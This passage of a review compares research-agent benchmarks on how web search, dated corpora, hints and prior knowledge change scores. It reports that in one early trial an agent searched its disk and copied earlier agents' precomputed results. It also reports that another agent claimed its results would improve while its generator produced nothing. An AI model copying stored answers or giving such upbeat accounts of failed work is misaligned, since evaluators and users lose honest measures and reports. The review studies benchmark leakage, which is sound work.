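Cole and colleagues also checked whether the snapshot service let through pages from after its cutoff. It returned none of 1,100 test items created after the dates they had set. An audit found material that was too recent, or that nobody could date, in 3 of 300 sessions searching for research papers and 1 of 300 searching for code libraries. In a more demanding check, a model used the service to forecast the answers to 150 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket. It did about as well as the market had done at the time, as expected if the model had no access to later information. However, the search engine slightly favoured papers and packages that became prominent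 after the cutoff.

The comparison therefore measures legitimate reading almost exclusively. OWE-Bench's clean-corpus score *K* is about equal to its closed-book score *C*, and it has no live-web score *W*. OWE-Bench requires any future run with search to use a web snapshot from before the tasks' release, because the tasks and the agents' logs are now public and the live web may contain solutions.

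### Proving published theorems again

Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured all three scores in *PACE*. They tested PACE, an agent for mathematical research, on ResearchProofBench. This applied mathematics benchmark concentrates on optimization, which underlies most methods for training models. One part of the benchmark asks the agent to re-prove 51 results from 24 published papers. The agent sees the statement of each result, with the necessary definitions and permitted assumptions, but not the source paper's title or the published proof.

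The mathematical setting is quite different from training models, but the design is the same as in a machine learning task with a withheld method.

Miao and colleagues ran the agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, under three conditions: no web access, restricted search, and the live web. In the restricted condition, the agent could search titles and abstracts on arXiv, the public archive of research papers, but only in versions released before the earliest known date on which the answer was public. It could not open the papers.

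A separate model, GPT-6 Astra, graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. It counted a proof as complete only if it reached the stated conclusion, used permitted assumptions and justified every step. Naming the theorem was not enough, but a valid proof could differ from the published one. The grader also scored each proof against a hidden list of 6 to 17 checkpoints, with weights totaling 100. The proof score gives credit for partly proved checkpoints, while a stricter measure counts only those proved in full.

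| Condition | Complete proofs, out of 51 | Proof score | Weight of checkpoints fully proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web (*C*) | 18 (35.29%) | 70.28 | 54.55% |
| Dated abstracts (*K*) | 20 (39.22%) | 75.16 | 60.75% |
| Live web (*W*) | 29 (56.86%) | 80.82 | 68.90% |
| *K* − *C* | 2 | 4.88 | 6.20 points |
| *W* − *K* | 9 | 5.66 | 8.15 points |

Agents produced 11 more proofs in the third condition, which had live web access, than in the first, an increase of 61%. The middle condition shows that abstracts of earlier work account for 2 of the 11. The other 9 came with the live web, and Miao and colleagues note that the live sources can include the published solutions themselves.

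The share of the gain that comes from dated abstracts depends on which of the three measures is used. Dated abstracts account for less than a fifth of the extra complete proofs but nearly half of the improvement in the proof score. So the abstracts seem to have helped the agent get further on many problems but not often finish the proof, while access to the live web helped it finish many more.

The higher proof scores came from fully proved checkpoints, not from a larger number of partly proved ones. A proof score is the weight of the fully proved checkpoints, plus partial credit for the others, minus deductions for any additional gaps. Subtracting the fully proved weight from the score leaves partial credit net of deductions, which falls from 15.7 points with no web to 14.4 with abstracts and 11.9 with the live web.

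One would expect this pattern if the agent had found some of the published proofs, because a published proof supplies every step. The pattern isn't conclusive, though, because the live web also added other material that could have helped. It provides the full texts of older papers, which a mathematician starting on the same problem could have read. An abstract may show that a useful theorem exists, but to apply the theorem an agent often needs its exact conditions, which are in the body of the paper. The live web also provides textbooks, lecture notes and papers from outside arXiv, as well as later work that neither cites nor repeats the withheld proof.

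The 9 proofs are therefore an upper limit on the apparent contribution of leaks in this comparison. Miao and colleagues do not report how many of the live-web proofs followed a visit to the source paper. A fourth condition would help to show how much leaks contributed. It could either give the agent the full texts of papers from before the cutoff or leave the web open but block the 24 source papers and their copies. Leaks would explain little of the gain if the agent still completed 27 or 28 proofs, and most of it if the total fell back to 21.

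GPT-5.6 Sol may have trained on some of the source papers, so some of the 18 proofs completed without web access may also be leaks. The benchmark favours recent papers, which makes this less likely.

The 2 proofs are more likely than the 9 to be due to chance, because the experiment has one graded proof per task in each condition and agents vary from run to run. Miao and colleagues also compared PACE with Iteris, another mathematical agent, under the same access rules. PACE alone completed six tasks and Iteris alone completed three, a net difference of three proofs. A difference of two could easily disappear if the experiment were repeated.

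The 9-proof difference is harder to dismiss, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many proofs were lost with the live web. If the live web gained 12 proofs and lost 3, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. If it gained 15 and lost 6, that probability would be about 8%. The small gain from abstracts is more believable than a 2-proof difference would be on its own, because the proof score and the checkpoint measure moved in the same direction, although all three measures come from the same 51 attempts.

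### Why the results differ

The two experiments largely agree about the effect of legitimate reading. OWE-Bench found no gain from a clean corpus, and ResearchProofBench found a small one that might be partly noise. The large effect appears only in *W* − *K*, which OWE-Bench was not designed to measure. Every known-proof task in ResearchProofBench has a published answer, while OWE-Bench's designers tried to ensure that their tasks had none.

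Finding the right text also helps an agent more with a proof than with a machine learning research task. A proof is text, so an agent that finds the right page has most of what it needs to submit. An agent that reads a paper on extending a language model's context still has to write the training code, fit the training into a fixed amount of compute time and find settings that work. This takes many hours even with a perfect description, and the hidden cases may expose mistakes the description doesn't cover.

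PACE is also built to consult the literature. It has a specialised role for acquiring and inspecting sources, and its longer investigations begin with a survey of relevant results. The agents in OWE-Bench had to decide for themselves whether to search, and mostly did not. This explains the weakness of the main OWE-Bench experiment, but not the result of the follow-up, where nearly every agent searched and the scores still did not change.

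Neither benchmark shows how much the literature would help on a typical machine learning project. Every ResearchProofBench task has an answer on the web, and no OWE-Bench task does. A real project is usually a mix of parts with published solutions, which a good researcher finds and reuses, and parts that are new. Contestants in the speedrun, for example, had a steady supply of new papers and code on almost exactly their problem, which a custom engineering task is unlikely to have.

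### Search and what the model already knows

The OWE-Bench experiment varied agents' access to pages but left their knowledge almost unchanged, so its result does not show that agents can do without the literature. The models in both arms had trained on a vast amount of it. They came out between August and October 2026, and the snapshot was dated 1 October, so it probably contained little recent work that was missing from their training data. Of the 180 retrieved ideas, 132 also appeared offline, which also suggests that search added little to what the models already knew.

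Web search can greatly improve a model's performance when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Outside machine learning, *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) compares three small commercial models with and without web search on the rules for shipping hazardous cargo. On questions that required looking up an entry in the official list of dangerous goods, search raised scores by an average of 25 percentage points. GPT-5.4 Mini rose from 32.2% to 81.9%, close to what large commercial models scored without search, so search roughly made up for the knowledge that the large models already had in their weights.

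Looking up a cargo entry is much easier than using a paper, and the entry is a complete answer, unlike a research method. But the comparison suggests the gain from search depends on the model as well as the task. Reading papers might help an older or smaller model on the OWE-Bench tasks where the newest models gained nothing.

Another experiment gives some idea of how much published knowledge agents use without looking anything up. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave six agent systems six machine learning tasks, such as identifying bird species, classifying emotions in text and forecasting the weather. Each system had 24 hours on one older Nvidia chip and could submit up to ten solutions. The web was open throughout, so the experiment did not compare agents with and without search. One system could not use the internet. The other five produced 60 runs, and the agent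 searched online for existing methods for its task in only 2 of them.

To see how original the solutions were, Yang and colleagues collected 327 human entries for the six tasks and divided each method into modules, such as the type of network or the way of combining predictions. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they make different choices:

*d*(*m*₁, *m*₂) = the number of modules *v* for which *x*ᵥ(*m*₁) ≠ *x*ᵥ(*m*₂)

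Here *x*ᵥ(*m*) is the choice that method *m* makes for module *v*. Of the agents' solutions, 45.3% were at distance 0 from some human method, and another 28.4% were at distance 1. Among the solutions that fitted the scheme, 95.3% of the individual choices had already appeared in the human entries.

Some of these matches may be independent rediscoveries, and broad categories make matches more likely. Still, the agents hardly ever searched for published methods and mostly built published methods and combinations of them, which is hard to explain without a great deal of prior knowledge. They would probably have produced much the same work without web search.

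Yang and colleagues placed the human papers and available code in the agent's environment in half the runs. The agent did better with the papers in 20 of 36 matched comparisons, worse in 15 and the same in 1, which is about what chance would give. But the agents opened only 5.4% of the references, and they consulted one of the three best for the task in only 8 of the 36 runs. As in the main OWE-Bench experiment, the comparison is better evidence about the effect of offering papers than about the effect of reading them.

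The even split may not hold for every task. On a task of sorting research papers by subject from their citation links, five of the six systems did better with the references, by about 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. On one of the forecasting tasks, four of the six did worse with them. With a single run in each condition and six tasks to choose from, both patterns could be chance. Runs of the same research agent can differ widely. On one task in *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent's average score was 30.75 ± 37.39 and its best of three was 80.4. OWE-Bench is unusual in repeating each task enough times to average out much of this variation.

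Agents may also gain little from search because they are not yet good at finding the papers that matter. *INSPIRE* (2026) tests this on 476 problems from computer science. The agent receives a description of an open research problem without its solution and searches the literature available three months before a later paper addressed the problem. The benchmark compares the agent's ranked list of papers with the earlier work that the later paper built on and cited. The score, nDCG@10, covers the first ten papers on the list and is higher when the most useful ones are near the top. The best agent scored 0.284 out of a possible 1.

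A low score doesn't prove that the agent's list was useless, since a different set of papers might have led to an equally good solution. But it does suggest that the null results reflect how well current agents search as well as the value of the literature. Agents also seem able to learn to search better. *INSPIRE* used hindsight to construct demonstrations of good searches, and these made agents better at searching on unseen problems, with no extra information at test time. An agent that could reliably find the few papers that mattered might gain from the web on tasks where today's agents do not.

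## Experiments that give agents the key idea or the source paper

An agent that gains nothing from web search may have missed the useful paper, or it may have found the paper and failed to make the method work. Researchers can separate these two failures by giving the agent the key idea at the start. If it still falls short, the problem is in applying the idea.

Let *N* be the agent's score without the idea, *H* its score with the idea, and *R* the score of the published method. Then

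*R* − *N* = (*H* − *N*) + (*R* − *H*)

Giving an agent the key idea separates what it lost by not having the idea from what it lost in carrying the idea out. If an agent scores 40 alone and 50 with the idea, and the published method scores 80, the missing idea accounts for 10 points of the 40-point gap and execution for the other 30.

These differences are easy to misread. *H* − *N* can be small because the agent couldn't use the idea, or because it already knew the idea and would have used it anyway. Usually the only way to distinguish these cases is to read the agent's code and logs. *R* − *H* depends on how much the hint contains. A two- or three-sentence hint leaves out settings and tricks that the full paper might supply, so some of what looks like poor execution may still be due to missing knowledge.

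A hint also changes what a task measures. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) built the 20 tasks in *InnovatorBench* from 14 papers on language models by deleting the code for each paper's main novelty. Each task has an optional hint, and they estimate that an experienced researcher could get about 80% of the score with it. They regard a run with the hint as a test of whether an agent can replicate a specific idea, and they switched the hints off in their main evaluation.

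### ResearchGym with and without a hint

*ResearchGym* is the most direct attempt to use a hint in this way on full research tasks. Its designers started with 1,387 papers that had won recognition at leading 2025 conferences. A language model and some automatic filters cut these to 90, and the designers chose five by hand. The tasks are:

- teaching an image classifier new classes without it forgetting old ones (continual learning)
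- splitting materials-science text into tokens without breaking up chemical names
- matching images with text when the queries differ from the training data
- explaining which parts of a time series led to a model's prediction
- deciding which past experiences a reinforcement learning system should train on again (replay)

The agent gets the paper's datasets, scoring code and baseline methods, but not the paper's own method. To check each task, the designers put the withheld method back and got close to the published scores.

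The main agent used GPT-5 and had one Nvidia A100 chip, with up to 12 hours and $10 of model usage per run. It could search the web, with a date filter and 160 blocked addresses, and look up papers through Semantic Scholar, an academic search service. It attempted each task three times. Only 1 of the 15 runs beat the best baseline supplied with the task. On average, the agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, most of which are further datasets or settings for testing the method.

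The designers then gave the same kind of agent a brief description of the withheld method's core idea, without code or settings, and ran each task once. The table shows scores as a fraction of the published method's score. The last column, calculated from the reported results, shows the score for submitting the best supplied baseline unchanged.

| Task | No hint, mean of three | No hint, best of three | Hint, one run | Supplied baseline |
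|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.403 | 0.943 | 0.885 | 0.99 |
| Materials text | 0.165 | 0.494 | 0.829 | 0.99 |
| Image–text matching | 0.626 | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.98 |
| Time series | 0.635 | 1.072 | no valid score | 0.96 |
| Replay | 0.141 | 0.343 | 0.021 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.763 | 0.533 | 0.95 |

The designers conclude that execution is a bigger bottleneck than ideas, because the agent did poorly even with an idea that was known to work. The last column gives this some support, since none of the four hinted runs with a score matched the baseline already in the agent's files.

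But the averages are weak evidence about how much the hint helped. The hinted average comes from one run per task, and this agent's results vary widely between runs. If the reported spreads are treated as standard deviations of independent runs, the standard error of the difference between 0.533 and 0.394 is about 0.2, which is larger than the difference. Comparing 0.533 with the best-of-three figure of 0.763 would be biased against the hint, because the hinted agent had only one try.

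The average also counts the time-series task as zero, although the hinted agent implemented the withheld method correctly and produced valid results. The grading script rejected them because the files were in the wrong folders. Those results come to about 0.77 of the published score, and including them raises the hinted average to about 0.69. With the zero, the missing idea accounts for 0.14 of the 0.61 gap between the agent and the published methods, and execution accounts for 0.47. With the rejected results included, the figures are 0.29 and 0.31. The claim that execution matters more than ideas therefore depends heavily on scoring this one task as zero.

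The large gain on materials text is also misleading, because it came from completing more of the task. The task has two primary datasets, and no run without a hint finished both, so even the best of them could earn only about half marks. The hinted run finished both, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy out of 100) of 75.7 and 67.5, but separate runs without the hint had reached 82.3 on the first dataset and 83.3 on the second.

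The individual runs tell more about execution than the averages do. On continual learning, the withheld method builds on LoRA, a cheap way to adapt a large model by training small additional matrices. It writes the total change to the model's weights after *t* tasks as

Δ*W* = *α*₁*D*₁ + *α*₂*D*₂ + … + *α*ₜ*D*ₜ

Each *D* is a direction of change, scaled to a standard size, and each *α* is a number that sets how far to move in that direction. For a new task, the method freezes the old directions and trains only the new direction and the *α*s. None of the three unhinted runs separated direction from distance in this way. The hinted agent implemented the idea faithfully but spent much of its budget on numerical and memory problems. It reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the baseline and 88.0% for the published method.

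The replay task went much worse. The hint described a generative model that invents useful new experiences for the system to train on. The agent's plan shows that it understood this idea, so the failure clearly came later. Its generator never produced a single experience, though the agent wrote during the run that results "will improve as long jobs continue". The final score was 71, against 3,395 for the baseline.

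The scores did not improve when the designers gave the best unhinted run on each task another 12 hours and $10. Changing the model may have helped more. OpenAI's Codex program running GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 0.621 without any hint, though this result also comes from single runs and used twice the original budget.

### How much the agents read

The instructions told agents to survey the literature before settling on an idea, but they rarely did. In the one run that beat the published method, on time series, the agent made no web searches. Its method explained the gap between the model's scores for its top two classes, rather than explaining the top class alone. The agent tested 13 versions over nine and a half hours. It scored higher than the published method on one of the task's two main measures (0.589 against 0.463) but lower on the other (0.525 against 0.602). The designers found that this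 combination of steps was new. But a 2022 conference paper had already proposed explaining a prediction by contrasting it with the alternatives, so GPT-5 could have known the general idea from training.

Without reading, the agents tended to propose versions of the same method. The designers looked at more than 20 continual learning runs, and in every one the agent combined LoRA with a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. The methods had different names and slightly different penalty formulas. On time series, four of five methods were variants of Integrated Gradients, a standard technique that was one of the baselines.

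Literature search may not have broken this habit, because the tasks themselves encouraged it. The description of the continual learning task advises agents to use "LoRa based or inspired techniques", and the designers left LoRA code in the starting files because the baselines needed it. The withheld method is itself a form of LoRA, just as the withheld time-series method is a form of Integrated Gradients. The agents had chosen the right family of methods but missed the specific improvement, which a targeted search might have helped them find.

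Whether the methods were really withheld depends partly on whether GPT-5 had seen the source papers in training. It is unlikely to have trained on the arXiv versions, because all five first appeared after its knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024. The papers on image–text matching and replay appeared only about three weeks after the cutoff, on 21 and 23 October 2024. The continual learning paper followed in January 2025 and the other two in June 2025.

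The search filter is less reassuring because the main text gives its cutoff as October 2024, but the appendix gives the actual setting as 31 December 2024. With the later date, both October papers pass the filter, and only the blocklist, which has 33 addresses for each, keeps the agent from them. The designers also describe the date filter as a setting of the web search service, so it would not cover papers fetched through Semantic Scholar. These gaps probably did little harm because the agents seldom searched, but they could matter for an agent that follows the instructions.

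Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex use later models than GPT-5, and the designers give no training cutoff for either. If those models trained on text from 2025, they may have seen some of the withheld methods, so their results are harder to interpret as a test of finding a new method.

A web filter also can't block answers stored on the agent's own machine. In an early trial, Claude Code searched the disk, found folders left by previous agents working on the time-series task, and copied their precomputed results. The designers isolated the workspaces before the final runs.

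### Hints for the NanoGPT speedrun

Zhao and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with hints at three levels of detail. Each of their 19 tasks gives the agent the program behind one speedrun record and asks for a program as fast as the next record. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

score = (*t*ᵢ − *t*′ᵢ₊₁) / (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₊₁)

Here *t*ᵢ is the time of the starting record, *t*ᵢ₊₁ the time of the next human record, and *t*′ᵢ₊₁ the agent's time. The Muon record cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, so an agent that got it down to 28.8 minutes would score 0.4.

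The hints were pseudocode (an outline of the program in simplified code), a prose description, and a short imitation of a research paper. A language model drafted them and people corrected them. The experiment covered four models from early 2025 and five strategies for searching through possible programs, with three repetitions of everything, for 6,840 runs in all.

Without hints, no combination of model and strategy averaged more than 0.2. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the five strategies when agents had hints.

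| Model | Pseudocode | Prose | Mini-paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.40–0.43 | 0.16–0.26 | 0.12–0.25 | 0.24–0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.07–0.20 | 0.06–0.10 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.24–0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.13–0.23 | 0.09–0.19 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.14–0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.05–0.18 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.06–0.34 | 0.10–0.31 |

Pseudocode for the change helped o3-mini a lot, though the model still recovered less than half of the speed-up. A mini-paper describing the same change, which is closer to what an agent would find in the literature, helped much less. So for this model, a large part of the difficulty was turning a description into a program.

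More information did not always help. With four of the five strategies, o3-mini did worse with all three hints than with pseudocode alone. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes that broke the program, which scored worse than the zero it would have received for leaving the program unchanged. With all three hints, though, it did about as well as o3-mini. An experiment with only one hint format could have suggested that knowledge helps or that it hurts, depending on the model tested.

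Zhao and colleagues also gave the models information they probably lacked. Record twelve relied on FlexAttention, which came out in August 2024, possibly after the cutoffs of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They added material from the blog post that introduced it, including usage examples. The average score on that task fell from 0.10 to 0.06 for o3-mini and from 0.09 to 0.07 for DeepSeek-R1. The drop matters little because both scores were already close to zero. But the documentation didn't improve the scores, even though a lack of documentation had been a plausible explanation for the models' failure.

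Errors also built up over successive tasks. When o3-mini had all three hints but had to start each task from its own previous program, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60% of the second when it started from the human program. Real projects are more like this chain than like separate tasks, so scores on separate tasks probably overstate how much a supplied idea would have helped these agents in practice.

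Some coding benchmarks test only whether a model can turn knowledge into working code. In ResearchCodeBench, models write code for methods from recent machine learning papers, with and without the paper. Two benchmarks from 2024, SciCode and ScienceAgentBench, had earlier tested adding background from experts to scientific programming problems. Somebody else has already chosen the method and defined the problem, which makes this coding ability easier to measure, but the results give little evidence of whether the model could run a project lasting a day.

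### Ideas from people and from another system

The hints so far described methods that the experimenters wanted the agent to reproduce. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) instead offered ideas as a starting point on seven open competition problems from machine learning conferences. These include unlearning (making a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data) and predicting rainfall from satellite images. A score of 0 matches the organisers' baseline, and 100 matches the best human entry.

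An agent running GPT-4o tried each problem in three ways: without added ideas, with ideas taken from research papers and top competitors' reports, and with ideas from Chain-of-Ideas, a system that arranges related papers into sequences and proposes a next step. The agent had eight attempts at each problem, and the best one counted. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores.

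| Source of ideas | Average of seven | Rainfall | Unlearning | Average of the other five | Problems with a score of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 47.5 | −18.0 | 1.7 | 2 |
| People | 3.5 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Chain-of-Ideas | 7.1 | 39.4 | 11.8 | −0.3 | 2 |

On average, human ideas appear to have made the agent slightly worse, but nearly all of the change in scores comes from two problems. On unlearning, ideas of either kind kept the agent from the very bad result it got alone. On rainfall, the agent did far better alone than with a human idea. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it did well alone because similar solutions, variants of a common image-processing network, are easy to find online. GPT-4o had probably learned that approach in training, and the human idea may have led it to try something harder to build. On the other five problems, all three versions stayed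 close to the baseline.

Human ideas did better on another measure in the same experiment. Zhang and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if it closed at least 5% of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry, and estimated the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts. Ideas raised that chance, and human ideas raised it more than those from Chain-of-Ideas. The last column of the table shows how the chance could rise while the average fell. A human idea got the agent past the 5% mark on one more problem, but the average fell, mostly because of the large loss on rainfall.

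The experiment therefore provides some evidence that good ideas help an agent get started. It does not support the view that a lack of ideas was GPT-4o's main limitation, because even with ideas from the best competitors, GPT-4o closed less than 4% of the gap to their results.

### What has changed with newer models

All of these comparisons used models released in 2024 or 2025, so their absolute scores are out of date. Agents now set records on the speedrun itself, as Aster did in early 2026, so o3-mini's difficulty with known improvements no longer describes the best systems. Newer models may also recall Muon and other records from training, which would shrink *H* − *N*.

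When supplied knowledge has little effect now, the cause is therefore probably different from what it was in early 2025. Agents then often couldn't build what the hint described, whereas the newer agents in OWE-Bench mostly found ideas on the web that they could also produce without it.

More recent experiments suggest that hints still help when they contain something the agent would be slow to discover. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) compares agents given an ordinary paper with agents given a structured record of the research, including practical rules and failed attempts. On all five tasks, the agent with the record made its first useful move earlier. On one task, it settled on a good approach after 9 minutes, while the agent with the paper spent about six hours varying its prompts and noticed the same approach after 395 minutes. On another, the agent with the paper tried an approach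 that failed, forgot the failure, and tried it again. The record had listed that approach as a dead end.

The early lead lasted to the end on only three of the five tasks. On the other two, the agent with the ordinary paper finished ahead, although the result was reversed with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's explanation is that a record helps more the further it goes beyond what an agent could discover for itself. This would fit the results from OWE-Bench, but five tasks are too few to establish it. Both groups also had the source material in some form, so the experiment measures the value of better documentation rather than of having a paper at all.

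Two experiments from November 2026 outside machine learning had broadly similar results. In *Memphis* (2026), an agent has to get lamps made in a simulated market. A hint about where to buy parts, who can wire them and what to use as a stand raised the average of one recent model, Sol, from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial. General knowledge would not supply these local facts.

*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests judgment by having agents estimate quantities using physics simulators, some of which have the physics wrong, and give a range for each answer. Telling agents to widen their ranges didn't help. Telling them the strategy that OpenAI's Astra model used did help, but mainly where they could follow it by adjusting a single setting. Without a hint, Astra's ranges already contained the true value about 95% of the time. So even recent models don't always carry out the right method when told what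 it is.

### Choosing what to read

An agent that is given an idea doesn't have to work out which one to try, because somebody has already chosen it after seeing that it worked. The hint for a ResearchGym task, for example, describes a method good enough to be published at a leading conference. An agent that searches the literature finds dozens of methods, most of which won't help with its problem, and has to decide which ones are worth a few hours of computing time.

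Giving agents the hint also means they don't have to decide whether to search the literature. ResearchGym's agents mostly skipped the literature survey even though their instructions called for one. An agent that uses a hint well might still never open a paper unprompted, in which case its score with the hint would be a poor predictor of its performance with a library.

Chain-of-Ideas comes closest to testing selection, because it proposes ideas based on the literature and a separate agent implements them. But the agent that runs the experiments never has to judge a paper, and it can't go back to the literature when an experiment fails, which is often when a researcher learns what to look for.

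A better test would compare the scores of an agent that receives only the source paper and an agent that receives it mixed in with, say, twenty others that look just as relevant but don't help. The difference would measure how much having to choose among papers lowers the score. The drop could be large for current agents, since those tested by Yang and colleagues left most of their supplied references unopened.

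## Experiments separating what a model remembers from what it looks up

An agent may open the right paper and gain nothing because the model already knew its contents. An open-book test score can't show whether this happened, because an agent that finds the answer on a web page gets the same mark as one that remembers it and opens the page only to check.

Testing the agent closed-book as well narrows the possibilities. Let *C* again be its closed-book score, *O* its score with search, and *F* the share of questions it could answer by searching if it remembered none of the answers. If the agent is right whenever it either remembers the answer or can find it, then

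*O* − *C* ≤ *F* ≤ *O*

*F* equals the lower end of this range if the agent could have found none of the answers it remembered, and the upper end if it could have found all of them.

The range of possible values for *F* can be wide. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) tested agents on BrowseComp, an older benchmark of 1,266 questions that require long web searches. With search, MiniMax M2.5 answered 73.0% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 69.8%. Without any tools, they answered 44.5% and 20.4%. *F* is therefore between 28.5% and 73.0% for MiniMax and between 49.4% and 69.8% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek may be much better at searching, even though MiniMax scores higher with search.

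### What agents do with a search tool

Across six models and four benchmarks, closed-book scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%. The highest on BrowseComp was MiniMax's 44.5%. These figures are generous because a model needed only one correct answer in four attempts and was told to commit to its best guess. They also don't necessarily reflect training contamination, since a model can learn the relevant facts from general training text without having seen the question.

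Fan and colleagues then let agents search a fixed library from which they had removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. The models' average score fell to 6.2%, from 26.1% without search. MiniMax's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

Fan and colleagues conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and lose direction when they find no confirmation. But the prompts may explain part of the fall. The closed-book instructions were to give a best guess, while the standard search instructions were to investigate rigorously using credible sources. An agent that drops a guess when it finds no support for it may be following the search instructions.

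The agents' logs give more direct evidence. In more than half of the searches, the key information in the query came from the model's own reasoning, not from anything it had retrieved. When a search returned a document supporting the answer, agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

### Questions about the last 90 days

Fan and colleagues built LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions, to test search without help from memory. Each question depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before they wrote it. The facts come from databases of news, films, games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes. The designers left out prominent events, which a model might learn about quickly, and facts that might change. One question describes an art film by two production companies, one of them named after a 1970s budgeting method. The answer is the title of an eight-minute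 film released in March 2026.

Three people tried each question, and the designers dropped it if anyone solved it within 30 minutes. They also dropped questions that a person could answer using only older pages.

Every model tested scored below 2% closed-book. The table shows average scores with search for six of the 11 models.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
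| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

Fan and colleagues describe the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points. Their detailed results range from 13.8 to 35.8, with nine of the 11 models losing between 27 and 36.

The new questions don't seem to be harder for people. A separate group of human searchers solved 31% of them, compared with 30% of the BrowseComp questions, in about the same time. The most likely explanation for much of the drop is therefore that memory helped the agents less on the new questions. The search engine may also have contributed, since all the agents used the same one and it may cover obscure new pages poorly.

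The claim that older rankings no longer predict performance is weaker. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.74, but much of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which ranked last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Among the other ten models, the correlation is about 0.92.

The protection is also temporary, as with any task built on recent material, so the benchmark needs a steady supply of new questions, which take a lot of work to write and check by hand.

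### From finding facts to doing research

Research benchmarks also need a closed-book baseline. The finding that agents search for what they already have in mind applies to them as well. In OWE-Bench, agents often named a method before looking it up.

Using recent facts would do much less to rule out prior knowledge in a research benchmark than in a test of factual recall. A question about an obscure film's title depends on one fact, which a model either has learned or hasn't, but general methods learned in training are still useful on a new research task.

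Relying on prior knowledge is also less of a fault in research than in a test of search. An agent that guesses the answer to a search question and then looks for confirmation is taking a shortcut, but thinking of a method and then running an experiment to see if it works is a normal part of research. A research benchmark therefore has little reason to eliminate prior knowledge, but it could measure how well an agent uses that knowledge when there is no answer to recall.

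### Predicting which idea will work

One such use is choosing between ideas before anyone has tried them, which agents skip when an experimenter gives them the right idea. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a test of this from conference papers. Each item describes two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The model predicts which idea did better on most of a set of benchmarks. Both results come from the same paper, so differences between laboratories don't affect the comparison.

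Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a search agent that summarised relevant papers. This system was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs, compared with 51.9% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. They describe the models that weren't fine-tuned as no better than random guessing. That may be too harsh, because they asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%.

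The experiment also gives some evidence that reading helps. On 600 of the pairs, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 42.0% with no papers, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of whole papers. Abstracts alone made it favour older ideas. The agents that gained little from abstracts in ResearchProofBench might therefore have gained more from full papers.

To prevent recall, each test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, which the paper gives as 1 June 2024, and the search agent could retrieve only papers from before that date. Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on shortcuts such as picking the newer idea, which could work well because papers usually report that their own method beats older ones. The system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. They then had a language model propose other shortcuts and tested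 289 of them. On pairs where a given shortcut would have led to the wrong answer, accuracy averaged 68.5%.

The strictest check used ideas that had never been published. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one for an earlier study, which yielded 33 usable pairs of a new idea and its baseline. The system picked the better one in 21 pairs (63.6%). This result is encouraging but far from conclusive. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and a system that always picked the new idea, or always picked the baseline, could also beat 50% if the new ideas mostly beat their baselines or mostly lost to them.

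The comparison with human experts is also small. The system was right on 29 of 45 pairs about language models, and the majority vote of five experts was right on 22. The experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction, much less than a researcher would normally spend before committing to a project.

A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), reports that small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models at a similar task. Apparently, size alone isn't enough, and models need training on past results to use their knowledge this way. The paper doesn't establish how much such predictions would help a system that generates and tests its own ideas.

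### Picking the papers behind a discovery

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a model can recognise which earlier work could lead to a new finding. Its example is backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, which the paper describes as the chain rule from calculus applied to adjusting a network with several layers.

The study used 1,386 papers published from 2024 onward in 12 disciplines, none of them computer science. A language model extracted each paper's research question, its main hypothesis and the two or three cited works that inspired it. Experts checked 62 of these breakdowns and found no major problem in 91.9% of them.

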